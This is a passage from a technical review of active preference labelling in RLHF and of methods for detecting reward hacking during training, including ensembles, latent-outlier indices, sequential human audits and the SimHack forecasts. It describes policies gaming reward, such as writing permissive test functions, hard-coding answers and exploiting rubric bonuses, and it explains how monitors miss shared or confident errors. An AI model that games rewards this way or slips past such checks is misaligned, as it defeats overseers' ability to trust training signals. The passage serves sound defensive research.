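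*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how lopsided comparisons slow learning. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raising a score difference from 0 to 0.1 changes the probability of winning by 2.5 percentage points. Raising it from 5 to 5.1 changes the probability by less than 0.07 points, so it takes a huge number of labels to tell those two differences apart. Chen and colleagues expect poor learning from methods that compare the current policy's answers with the starting policy's, because the current policy's answer wins nearly every time, even when it is far from the best available. Their method periodically replaces the comparison policy with a better one.

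An unpredictable answer isn't always worth collecting, because people may really be evenly split. A good rule has to measure how much a label could change the reward model, as the ensemble did in Asghari and colleagues' experiment. Here the software also decides whether to ask at all.

### A rule for skipping questions

Theorists study this decision as a *contextual dueling bandit*. In each of T rounds, the learner receives a context, such as a prompt, and proposes two actions, such as answers. It may ask a person which is better. The reply is noisy, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. *Query complexity* is the number of rounds in which the learner asks. Regret is again the reward lost compared with always giving the best answer.

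Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, designed an algorithm that keeps both numbers low. Like Ruan and colleagues, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d numbers, called features, that describe each answer. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner estimates the weights from all the human labels so far.
2. It picks one answer at random as a baseline. For every possible answer, it adds the estimated advantage over the baseline to a bonus for uncertainty, and it selects the answer with the highest total.
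3. It calculates the uncertainty of this pair.
4. If the uncertainty is no higher than a threshold Γ, the learner uses the pair without asking and leaves the policy unchanged.
5. If the uncertainty is higher, the learner replaces the selected answer with one drawn from the current policy and asks a person to compare it with the baseline. It records the label and makes answers with high totals more likely.

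The uncertainty of a pair is

u = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Here v is the list of differences between the two answers' features. Σ is a matrix that starts small and grows by vvᵀ with every labelled pair, so it records which differences people have already judged. With a single feature, Σ is a number. If it starts at 1 and every labelled pair differs by 1 in that feature, the uncertainty after n labels is 1/√(1 + n). With Γ = 0.1, the learner requests 99 labels and then stops. If a pair later differs in a second feature that no label has covered, its uncertainty is 1 and the learner starts requesting labels again.

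Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

Regret ≤ Õ(d²/Δ) and Queries ≤ Õ(d²/Δ²)

The *gap* Δ is the smallest difference in true reward between the best answer and any worse one, over all prompts. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors, none of which depend on T. If we ignore those factors and set d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, regret stays near 1,000 and the number of queries near 10,000, whether the run lasts a million rounds or a billion. Halving the gap doubles the regret and quadruples the number of queries.

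The learner needs to know Δ in advance to set Γ. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, which could itself use up labels. The bound also grows with d², where d is the number of features. For a reward model with 4,000 features, d² is 16 million before dividing by Δ². The number of labels actually needed may be far lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a language model developer would need fewer labels with this method.

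### Half the labels on a language model

Ji and colleagues also built a version for language models and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 62,000 pairs of answers from an existing dataset. The dataset already included labels, but the software used one only when its rule required it.

This version replaces the formula for u with the predicted difference between the two answers' scores. The software requests a label if the difference is below a threshold, normally 1.5, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 82% that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. (The printed formula has the inequality the wrong way round, but the text and results make the rule clear.) Above the threshold, the software uses the model's own prediction as the label, called a *pseudo-label*. Ji and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't cover this version.

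The table shows the average score over six benchmarks and the scores on two of them. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

| Training | Labels | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| DPO, earlier checkpoint | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
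| Threshold 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| Threshold 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| Threshold 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| Threshold 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 29.3 |

With a threshold of 1.5, the method beat ordinary DPO while using about half the labels. But ordinary DPO had made nearly all its progress by 35,700 labels, so stopping it there would have achieved much of the same saving. The method's lead also depends on TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, its average is 0.3 points lower than that of DPO with all the labels.

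Choosing which pairs to label doesn't seem to have helped by itself. When the researchers dropped the high-confidence pairs instead of pseudo-labeling them, the average score was 58.4 to 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels, slightly worse than ordinary DPO with 35,700. The gain apparently came from training the model on its own predictions, which is risky if those predictions are wrong. With a threshold of 1.0, the model supplied about three quarters of the labels itself, and its GSM8K score fell 7.5 points below the starting model's.

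The experiment used answers from a fixed dataset, so it also can't show whether the rule would request labels when a policy begins to exploit its reward model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on the current policy's answers, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges in place of people. Its selection rule had no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

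Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When a 2-billion-parameter model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points under two of the judges. With active selection, accuracy barely changed.

Oh and colleagues chose prompts where the policy's answers were least predictable, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Ji and colleagues' rule would skip such pairs, so this result isn't evidence against the rule. The result does fit the argument that labels on predictable comparisons add little.

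### Fewer questions or less regret

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) uses a different test for whether to ask. The learner keeps every preference function consistent with the labels so far, and doesn't ask if all of these functions rank the same answer first. It therefore ignores uncertainty that couldn't change its choice, and it doesn't need to know Δ.

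They also prove a limit on how many labels any algorithm can save. An algorithm that guarantees regret of order T^(1 − β) on every problem needs at least on the order of T^(2β) queries on some problem. Here β is a number from 0 to ½, and a larger β means a stricter guarantee. It is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curve. For T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the trade-off is as follows.

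| β | Regret | Queries | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 |

Getting regret down from 31,600 to 1,000 takes a thousand times as many labels, and the learner ends up asking in practically every round.

This happens because small differences take many labels to detect. Errors shrink only with the square root of the number of labels, so telling apart two answers that differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² labels. A learner that uses fewer can't tell which answer is better and may lose Δ in every round. To keep regret near 1,000 over a million rounds, it has to detect a difference of 0.001, which takes about a million labels. If regret of 31,600 is acceptable, it only has to detect a difference of 0.032, which takes about 1,000 labels.

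#### A clear gap

In the hard problems used in this proof, the gap between the best and second-best answers shrinks as T grows. If the gap stays at 0.1, about 100 labels are enough to tell which of two answers is better, however long the run lasts. After that, the learner gives the best answer every time, so it incurs no more regret and needs almost no more labels.

Sekhari and colleagues prove this for more general preference functions. With a gap of Δ, remaining functions that disagree about the best answer must also differ by at least Δ in how strongly they prefer some answer to another. The labels can permit disagreements that large only a limited number of times. The limit depends on the *eluder dimension*, which measures how long a class of functions can keep making new predictions that earlier observations don't determine. In favourable problems, the bound on queries grows only with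 the logarithm of T.

Prompts for language models rarely have a clear gap between the best answer and the next best, because a good answer usually has paraphrases that are almost as good. Sekhari and colleagues allow for some prompts with small gaps, but their bound guarantees a reduction in labels only if such prompts are rare. A developer could instead ignore small differences and stop asking once the remaining candidates are within 0.01 of each other. Over a million prompts, the resulting regret would be up to about 10,000, and telling two answers apart would take about 10,000 labels, as in the middle row of the table.

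### Whether an answer is worth its price

Choosing a tolerance of 0.01 implicitly sets how much a label is worth. Decision theory makes that judgment explicit through the *value of information*, the expected improvement in later decisions from learning something before making them. A label is worth buying if this value exceeds its cost.

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to an agent that sees its reward only when it queries for it. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, including the rewards it never sees, minus a fixed amount c for each query. In bandit problems, its worst-case regret over T rounds, including these deductions, grows as T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, the point in the table where regret and queries are equal.

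The best strategy in their bandit problem is to ask for feedback for a while and then stop for good. If the agent doesn't ask in one round, it knows no more in the next and has fewer rounds left in which to use what it might learn, so the value of asking can only have fallen. This reasoning assumes that the problem stays the same. In a training run, the policy can start giving new kinds of answers at any time, which may make labels worth requesting again.

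An agent that calculates the value of one label at a time stops asking too early. One more label seldom changes which action looks best, so its immediate value is often close to zero, even when fifty labels together would be very useful. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many labels in a row it would take to change which action looks best. The agent asks only if their total cost is below an adjustable constant times the expected loss from committing to the current best-looking action for the rest of the run.

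Suppose this takes 50 observations at a cost of 2 each, the constant is 1, and committing now would lose an expected 0.02 per round. With 10,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 200, more than the 100 the observations would cost, so the agent keeps observing. With 4,000 rounds left, the expected loss is 80, so it stops observing. In simulations over 10,000 rounds, this rule came close to the best alternative but never beat it. Its performance was more consistent when the cost of observations changed.

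High uncertainty doesn't make a label valuable if no decision depends on it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the starting position in chess. Every game includes it, so knowing its reward wouldn't help anyone choose a move. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, an environment in which the agent should observe every reward, despite a penalty for each observation, because every reward affects its first choice. For a language model, a strange answer that the policy will almost never give may therefore deserve less attention than a pattern that appears in half its answers and whose reward is only slightly uncertain.

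### Choosing a whole batch of questions

Most of these rules assume that a person answers each question before the next one is asked. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) adapt the approach to people who label in batches. They use *experimental design*, a branch of statistics for choosing in advance which measurements would be most informative.

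Between batches, the algorithm repeatedly trains a policy against a reward function drawn at random from the plausible ones. It pairs that policy's behaviour with the behaviour of a policy trained on the best current reward estimate, and stores the pairs without labels. It also tracks how much information labelling all the stored pairs would add, which it can calculate without the labels because the amount depends only on the pairs' features. When the total would exceed the previous level by a set factor, such as two, the algorithm stops and requests a batch of labels. Rare policy switching uses the same doubling rule, but here the rule decides when people should start labelling.

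A *D-optimal* design measures information by the determinant of Σ. If Σ is diagonal, the determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. Suppose past labels have built up 100 units of information on one feature, such as length, and 4 on another, such as accuracy, so the determinant is 400. Labeling a pair that differs by 1 in length alone raises it to 404, while labeling a pair that differs by 1 in accuracy alone raises it to 500. Doubling the determinant takes 100 labels of the first kind or 4 of the second.

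The algorithm builds the batch by repeatedly adding the pair that raises the determinant most. It stops early if the selected pairs provide as much information as labelling every stored pair once. People can then label the whole batch at the same time. The number of batches again grows as d log T, which is a drawback for large reward models.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a program supplying the preferences. The version with experimental design performed best and used significantly fewer labels than the others, which needed at most 150. The researchers acknowledge that harder tasks and real human feedback would be a stronger test. They also point out that Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound still applies, so the reduction in labels depends on the problem being favourable.

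It may be better to request labels where the reward model is unsure which answer is better than to reduce uncertainty everywhere. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a D-optimal design accounts for how wide an uncertainty range is but not where it lies. Suppose the score difference between two answers is between 0.5 and 2.5 for one pair, and between −0.2 and 0.3 for another. The first range is wider, but the first answer scores higher throughout it. In the second pair either answer could score higher, so Zhao and Jun would request a label for that pair. Their methods needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data.

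Asking only when the reward model is unsure makes sense if the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. It is less clearly right for training a policy with a KL penalty, because the size of the score difference then determines how far the policy moves towards the better answer. A developer worried about overoptimization may care a lot whether an answer leads by 0.5 or 2.5.

### When the reward model is confidently wrong

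Like the batched bandit theorems, these guarantees assume *realizability*, which means that the true reward or preference function is one of those the learner considers. Sekhari and colleagues allow more general functions than weighted sums, but the true one must still be in the class. The learner can then safely stop asking when all the remaining functions agree, because the true one is very likely among them. Without realizability, the remaining functions can all agree on a wrong answer.

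Suppose a reward model scores answers only by length and politeness, but people also care whether the citations are real. After thousands of labels, the model has little uncertainty left about length or politeness. If the policy then starts inventing citations in long, polite answers, u is still small and the learner doesn't ask. The formula for u depends on which pairs people judged, not on whether their choices matched the predictions. In the earlier example, uncertainty reaches 0.1 after 99 labels even if most of the predictions were wrong.

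The rule that Ji and colleagues used for language models is more exposed to this problem. It treats a large score difference as certainty, so people would be least likely to review the errors that a pause should correct. If optimization produces an exploit that scores 3 points more than an honest answer, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 95%. That is well above the 82% cutoff, so the software would skip the human label, record the exploit as the winner and train on that result.

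*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a system that sends uncertain pairs to a stronger language model instead of to people, and uses the verdicts directly in policy training. The system would still miss the reward model's confident errors, because it sends only uncertain pairs to the stronger model.

#### Ensembles

A developer can train several reward models and ask people for feedback whenever the models disagree. Using disagreement between models to choose examples is a standard method in *active learning*, the field that studies which data to label. Comparing several models can reveal errors that a single model would make with confidence, provided the models make different errors.

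Suppose each of five reward models has a 30% chance of overrating a particular exploit. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it only 0.2% of the time. If they share their errors, all five overrate it 30% of the time, and no human is asked because the models agree. Reward models that start from the same language model and learn from the same labels are probably closer to the second case. The ensemble in Asghari and colleagues' study shared most of its network, so its disagreement could reveal little about features that the shared part had failed to learn. Developers can also use disagreement as an alarm for the whole run, but it can miss shared errors too.

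#### Optimistic exploration

Another option is to raise the scores of unfamiliar answers so that the policy tries them and people get to judge them, as Ji and colleagues' bonus in step 2 does. This is the opposite of the pessimism that Xu and colleagues used when no new labels were coming, and it relies on labels arriving soon enough to correct the inflated scores. If labelling is slow, the policy could spend many steps learning to produce answers that score well only because nobody has judged them.

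The bonus also has to favour unfamiliar answers in practice. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that a common type of bonus doesn't. With the usual KL penalty, it leads to the same policies as no bonus. With several other penalties, it pushes the policy towards answers that the starting policy already gives often. Their proposed bonus corrects for how likely the starting policy is to give each answer, and it outperformed several earlier bonuses in their tests.

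Even a bonus that works as intended may not help find the invented citations in the example. The bonus depends on the same estimate of uncertainty, or on how rare an answer was at the start, and a long, polite answer with a false reference may not be unusual by either measure.

#### Random audits

A developer can also reserve some labels for outputs chosen at random, however certain the reward model is about them. This can catch an exploit without a good estimate of uncertainty, but only if the exploit is common enough to appear in the sample and people can recognize it. If 1% of outputs contain an exploit, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 26%.

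Finding an example of an exploit is easier than noticing exploits in the number of disagreements. Suppose the reward model is 95% certain about each of the 300 audited pairs. People should then disagree with it about 15 times, give or take 4, even if nothing is wrong. Three exploits would raise the expected count to about 18, which is within that normal variation. If exploits reached 10% of outputs and people rejected them all, there would be more than 40 disagreements and the problem would be obvious. Catching it sooner requires labellers to give reasons for their choices, or someone to read the answers on which people and the reward model disagree.

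Audits use up some of the labels that selective labelling saves. Setting aside 10% of 30,000 labels would allow ten audits of 300 over the run, and most of those labels would confirm what the reward model already predicted. Some independent check still seems necessary. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a system for choosing preference labels efficiently, advises developers to monitor for reward model failures and shifts in the data. Auditing more of the highest-scoring outputs would probably find exploits sooner, since optimization makes those outputs more common, but a developer would still need some fully random checks to estimate how widespread a problem is.

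## Whether exploitation can be noticed in time

Rules for whether to ask about a single pair of answers don't determine when to pause the whole run. A trigger for pausing the run has to fire soon after exploitation begins to do better than a fixed schedule. With a pause every 200 steps, an exploit that starts at a random moment continues for 100 steps on average before the next pause. A trigger that usually fires 150 steps after an exploit starts is worse than that schedule, even if it never misses an exploit.

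The tolerable delay also varies a lot. The legal-reasoning policy in *Better Call Reward* lost a third of its correct answers in 30 steps, while the gold reward in one run of *Rent-Seeking Language Models* stayed flat for 230 steps after its peak.

### Signals that need no new labels

#### Distance travelled

A KL budget that resets at each pause is the cheapest trigger, because developers already compute the KL divergence for the penalty.

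The weakness of a KL threshold is that the safe limit varies from run to run, partly because it depends on the reward model. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained 1.4-billion-parameter policies against two kinds of reward model, using simulated preference labels. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score fell at high KL while the proxy score kept rising. With the paper's own design, both scores kept rising as KL grew. A KL threshold that suited the ordinary reward model would have paused the other run unnecessarily.

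KL is more useful for deciding when to look for problems. A developer could check the policy's answers each time KL rises by another nat. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so these checks would come increasingly often. If the first came at step 100, the fourth would come at step 200 and the fifth at step 224.

#### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can also track how widely an ensemble's scores spread during the run. Running five models takes about five times as much compute as running one. The most effective way to make the models differ is to pretrain a separate language model for each, which takes far more compute.

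*Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives some support to this signal. The researchers sampled summaries from the policy every 2,000 training steps and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and was lower between reward models that had been pretrained separately.

However, the researchers also found five exploits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in one preference dataset, but in roughly half of the policy's answers after training. On another task, the summaries doubled in length. Disagreement about other answers might still have set off an alarm, but it would not have identified these exploits. The researchers argue that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training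 data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that every evaluator model shares. The scores are the same whether an answer is good or every model overrates it by the same amount, so the developer needs outside evidence to tell which is true.

Their formulas also show why low disagreement is no reassurance. If J models make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

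Variance of the average error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The disagreement among the models and the error variance left after averaging them always add up to σ². With five models and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.80 and an error variance of 0.20. At a correlation of 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the error variance rises to 0.92. A developer sees only the 0.08, which could also come from five models that are nearly always right.

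Ensembles are probably more useful for preventing exploitation than for detecting it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), PPO overoptimized less when the researchers combined the ensemble's scores cautiously. They also needed a small KL penalty to eliminate overoptimization.

#### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model converts each answer into a list of internal numbers before it produces a score. Miao and colleagues designed InfoRM so that this list, the *latent representation*, keeps information that predicts people's choices and discards the rest. Its training maximizes

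I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here X is the pair of answers, S is its representation and Y is the person's choice. I(S; Y) is the *mutual information* between S and Y, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term is the information that S carries about the answers beyond what the choice accounts for, and β sets the penalty on it. If a formatting detail doesn't help predict choices, keeping it in S adds to the penalty and brings no benefit.

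After this training, exploitative answers tended to lie far from the starting policy's answers in the latent representation. Miao and colleagues turned this into an alarm:

1. They group the current policy's answers into clusters of similar representations.
2. For each cluster, they measure the distance from its centre to the nearest answer from the starting policy.
3. They multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add up the results.

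Suppose 90 answers form a cluster at distance 0.1 and 10 form another at distance 5. The index is 90 × 0.1 + 10 × 5 = 59, and 50 of that comes from the 10 unusual answers. In a run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this index with one that has a clearer scale. They measure how far each answer lies from the average starting answer, adjusting for how much the starting answers vary in each direction. The new index is the share of answers at distances that fewer than 1% of starting answers should reach, so it should be about 1% before training. It stayed low early in their runs and then rose sharply, across four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

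The developer has to train an InfoRM model and run a sample of answers through it at each check. The InfoRM model is needed because outliers in ordinary reward models did not reliably correspond to exploits. It can still monitor a run that uses an ordinary reward model, as it did in the run where the index jumped.

It is less clear whether the alarm comes early enough. A useful trigger has to rise before the answers get much worse, and the 2024 paper acknowledges some lag. The evidence that outliers are exploits comes from GPT-4, which the researchers asked to look for known problems such as excessive caution, repetition and off-topic answers. Because the index measures outliers in the representation, it might miss an invented citation in an otherwise ordinary answer and flag a new and better style of answer.

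#### Stalled progress

A developer could also ask for help when learning stops. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tests this idea, called SPARQ, on a simulated robot arm learning to pick up a cube. The software requests help when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. A simulated expert then chooses the arm's next movement. The software can make only a fixed number of requests and must wait for a set period after each one.

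| When the software asked | Final success | Share of question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with constant asking, but random asking did just as well. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H suggest the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any time.

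The robot's software tracked real progress, such as the distance to the cube, but language model training usually lacks such a measure. In RLHF, the readily available measure is the proxy score, which keeps rising during exploitation, so a stall trigger would not fire. Discovering an exploit could even end a stall by giving the policy a new way to raise its score. A policy that is not exploiting the proxy would set off the trigger once it had learned all it could.

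In the *EvalStop* simulation, a rule that waited for the training loss to level off missed 62% of the reward-hacking runs and stopped 25% of the healthy ones. A rule based on evaluation scores did far better, but the simulation assumed that those scores reflected true quality. For open-ended answers, the closest equivalent to such scores is usually human judgment.

### A small human audit

In an audit, people compare an answer from the current policy with one from a saved checkpoint, without knowing which is which. If the policy's quality hasn't changed, the older answer should win about half the time. Suppose the developer wants to pause if the older answer's win rate has reached 60%, and accepts a 5% risk of pausing needlessly and a 5% risk of missing the decline.

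With a sample size fixed in advance, this takes about 265 comparisons. The statistician Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* takes about 130 on average, because it can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. The developer keeps a running total that starts at zero and updates it after each comparison:

- If the older answer wins, add ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.182.
- If the newer answer wins, add ln(0.4/0.5), or −0.223.
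- If the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, pause the run.
- If it reaches −2.94, end the audit and continue training.

Each comparison adds to a running total the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at a 60% win rate than at 50%. When the true rate is 60%, the total rises by an average of 0.020 per comparison. It ends at 2.94 in 95% of audits and at −2.94 in the other 5%, which averages to 2.65. An audit therefore takes an average of 2.65/0.020, or about 130, comparisons.

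The number of comparisons saved depends on the true win rate. At 80%, the test needs only about 30 comparisons, so people can confirm a severe decline quickly. At 55%, halfway between the two hypotheses, it needs about 210 on average and sometimes far more. Developers who get verdicts in batches will overshoot the stopping point somewhat.

#### Checking repeatedly

Wald's test answers one question at one time, but exploitation can begin at any point in a run. If a developer runs 20 separate audits of a healthy policy, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. If the developer instead runs one long test, hundreds of good results early in the run push the total far below zero, and a later decline has to cancel them out before it can trigger a pause.

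*Change-point detection* is used when a process may shift at an unknown time. In one standard method, *CUSUM* (short for cumulative sum), the developer follows Wald's test but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so early successes can't offset later failures. Only the upper boundary remains, and the run pauses when the total reaches it.

Raising this threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. For the 50% and 60% win rates above, standard approximations give the following averages.

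| Threshold | Comparisons between false alarms | Comparisons to detect a decline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 105 |
| 4 | 2,700 | 155 |
| 5 | 7,600 | 205 |

Raising the threshold by one point makes false alarms about three times as rare and delays detection by about 50 comparisons. This is worthwhile as long as 50 comparisons don't take many training steps. Suppose people compare 25 pairs for every 10 steps and the threshold is 4. On average, the alarm sounds about 60 steps after the older answer's win rate rises to 60%, plus the time it takes to get labels back, and false alarms occur about once every 1,080 steps. If the win rate jumps to 80%, detection takes about 40 comparisons, or 16 steps.

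*EvalStop* uses a simplified form of change-point detection that stops a run after two declines in a row. In the simulation, checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. At the normal spacing of 15%, a rule that waited for four declines almost never stopped a run, presumably because quality peaked past the halfway point and too few checks remained.

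#### Choosing the older checkpoint

An audit can miss a decline if the developer compares the policy with the wrong checkpoint. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a policy past the peak would still beat the starting policy, by a shrinking margin, until it had lost its entire gain.

A very recent checkpoint has the opposite problem, because the policy may have changed too little since it was saved. Under the test above, the running total tends to fall whenever the older answer wins less than about 55% of the time, so a policy could get slightly worse from each checkpoint to the next without setting off the alarm. A reasonable compromise is to compare with the best checkpoint so far, and replace it only when a newer one has clearly beaten it.

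Developers could need fewer human labels if they used a stronger language model as the auditor. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in such a judge look exactly like an error shared by every reward model, so an unreliable judge makes the reward models seem worse than they are. Their correction uses two judges whose errors are unrelated. They consider it most credible when the two work differently, such as an exact checker and a language model.

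### Forecasting exploitation before a run

If developers could predict when exploitation will take over, they could schedule the first pause accordingly. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted this for models learning to write code. They recorded 325 training runs under 33 *recipes*, meaning combinations of starting model, prompt order and training settings.

Each programming problem had a loophole. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function without showing it, and the model could write its own version that accepted incorrect code. In the others, the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. A solution received full reward if it passed either the real tests or the flawed check. Deng and colleagues defined *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the outputs were hacks.

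#### Why the initial hacking rate wasn't enough

Models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner, and models with the same starting point reached it at very different times under different recipes.

This is partly because the training method compares each output's reward with the average for the same prompt and divides the difference by the standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 16 solutions, one of which is a hack, and every solution compiles. If the other 15 fail, the hack's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, and training strongly reinforces it. If seven of the others solve the problem honestly, the hack's reward is only 1 standard deviation above. If all 15 do, the hack's reward equals the average, and training doesn't reinforce it. How strongly training reinforces a hack therefore depends on how often the model can solve that problem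 honestly, which the overall hacking rate doesn't measure.

Training can't reinforce a hack until one appears, so when exploitation starts also depends on chance. If 1% of a model's solutions to a problem are hacks, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including at least one, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance. In these experiments, exploitation tended to start earlier with more attempts per prompt. Reinforcing a hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others, so hacking may start to spread from a few problems without showing up in the average rate.

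Exploitation began earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in the run, where few honest solutions compete with the hacks.

#### What the simulator predicted

For each problem, SimHack keeps the probabilities that the model solves it, hacks it or does something else. At every simulated step it draws a set of outputs, then adjusts the probabilities for all the problems. It learns the size of these adjustments from real runs.

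Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset in runs of a 4-billion-parameter model for each of eight recipes. The predictions differed from the real medians by 11.3% on average, and the predicted and real rankings of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict its other runs was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

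Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, probably because its runs rarely reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step instead. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

The ten small runs took about 133 processor-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. By that count, simulation takes less compute when a developer wants to compare three or more recipes. But the 133 hours don't include the outputs that Deng and colleagues sampled from the untrained model. They sampled 1,024 per problem, about a million in total for the main set of problems, which is roughly as many as 20 ordinary training runs produce.

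They also used the simulator to choose four new problem orders. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. Before onset, models trained on the new orders also wrote correct code without hacking more often, a relative increase of 4.7%.

#### Using a forecast to time a pause

Waiting until half of all outputs are hacks is very late to pause. If the odds of hacking doubled every 20 steps, the rate would take about 130 steps to rise from 1% to 50%. A developer who wants to pause at 1% would need a forecast for that point, where the rate is harder to measure and chance matters more. Pausing at the 20th percentile of the predicted onsets would be safer than pausing at the median, because only a fifth of runs should reach onset earlier, but onset is still defined as a 50% hacking rate.

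The forecasts also depend on a program that can identify every hack and on reference runs with the same problems and loopholes. Both are possible when code has reliable hidden tests. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such list of loopholes, and an exploit that nobody has recognized can't appear in the reference data. A developer with a reliable detector could also watch the hacking rate during the run, so SimHack is more useful for choosing a recipe than for deciding when to pause.

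*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) looked for earlier signs in the policy itself, also in coding tasks with loopholes. It tested whether the policy could judge if a solution was correct, predict if the flawed check would accept it, and reason about how the two differed. Scores on these tests predicted when hacking would take hold and how severe it would be, even when few outputs were hacks. But the abilities persisted when an accurate reward suppressed open hacking, so a high score could also cause a false alarm.

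### Finding the onset in training logs

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied *rubric-based* training on tasks without an answer key, where a language model judges each answer against written criteria. They added a known flaw to the judge's score by giving a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as self-praise, a certain phrase or a fixed layout. This let them track the score with and without the bonus while a 4-billion-parameter model trained against the total.

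The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs. The researchers dated the onset of exploitation to the step where the bonus had visibly inflated the average score and the feature appeared in 15% to 30% of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common result. Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478, so no fixed step for a first pause would have suited every run. In one run, the choice of thresholds alone moved the onset by 142 steps.

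The timing depended on how the feature related to good answers early in training. In the first 60 steps, the features that the model exploited soonest were about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, or slightly more common. In the two runs with the latest onsets, the odds of the feature appearing in a successful answer were only a little over half the odds in an unsuccessful one. Training for quality probably discouraged those features at first. The pattern is tentative because there were only six runs, but it agrees with SimHack's finding that a behaviour's initial frequency isn't enough to predict its spread.

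The researchers then tested whether language models could find the onset from the prompts, answers and total scores, without seeing the bonus. The best detector was an agent that could choose which steps to read and could run its own calculations. Its errors added up to 120 steps over the six runs, and 82 of those came from the run with the uncertain onset. The agent cost about five cents per run.

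Two simpler monitors read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and each missed three of the six runs. Access to the scores did not help. A closing line such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in one answer, and a reader can see the problem only by comparing early answers with later ones. Human auditors who read answers one at a time could easily miss it too.

These results don't show that the agent would work as a trigger. It searched complete logs, so it could use answers from long after the onset to work out what to look for in earlier ones. A live detector would have only the answers written so far. Even with the full logs, the agent placed the onset late in four of the six runs. The test also included only runs with exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often the agent would interrupt a healthy run.

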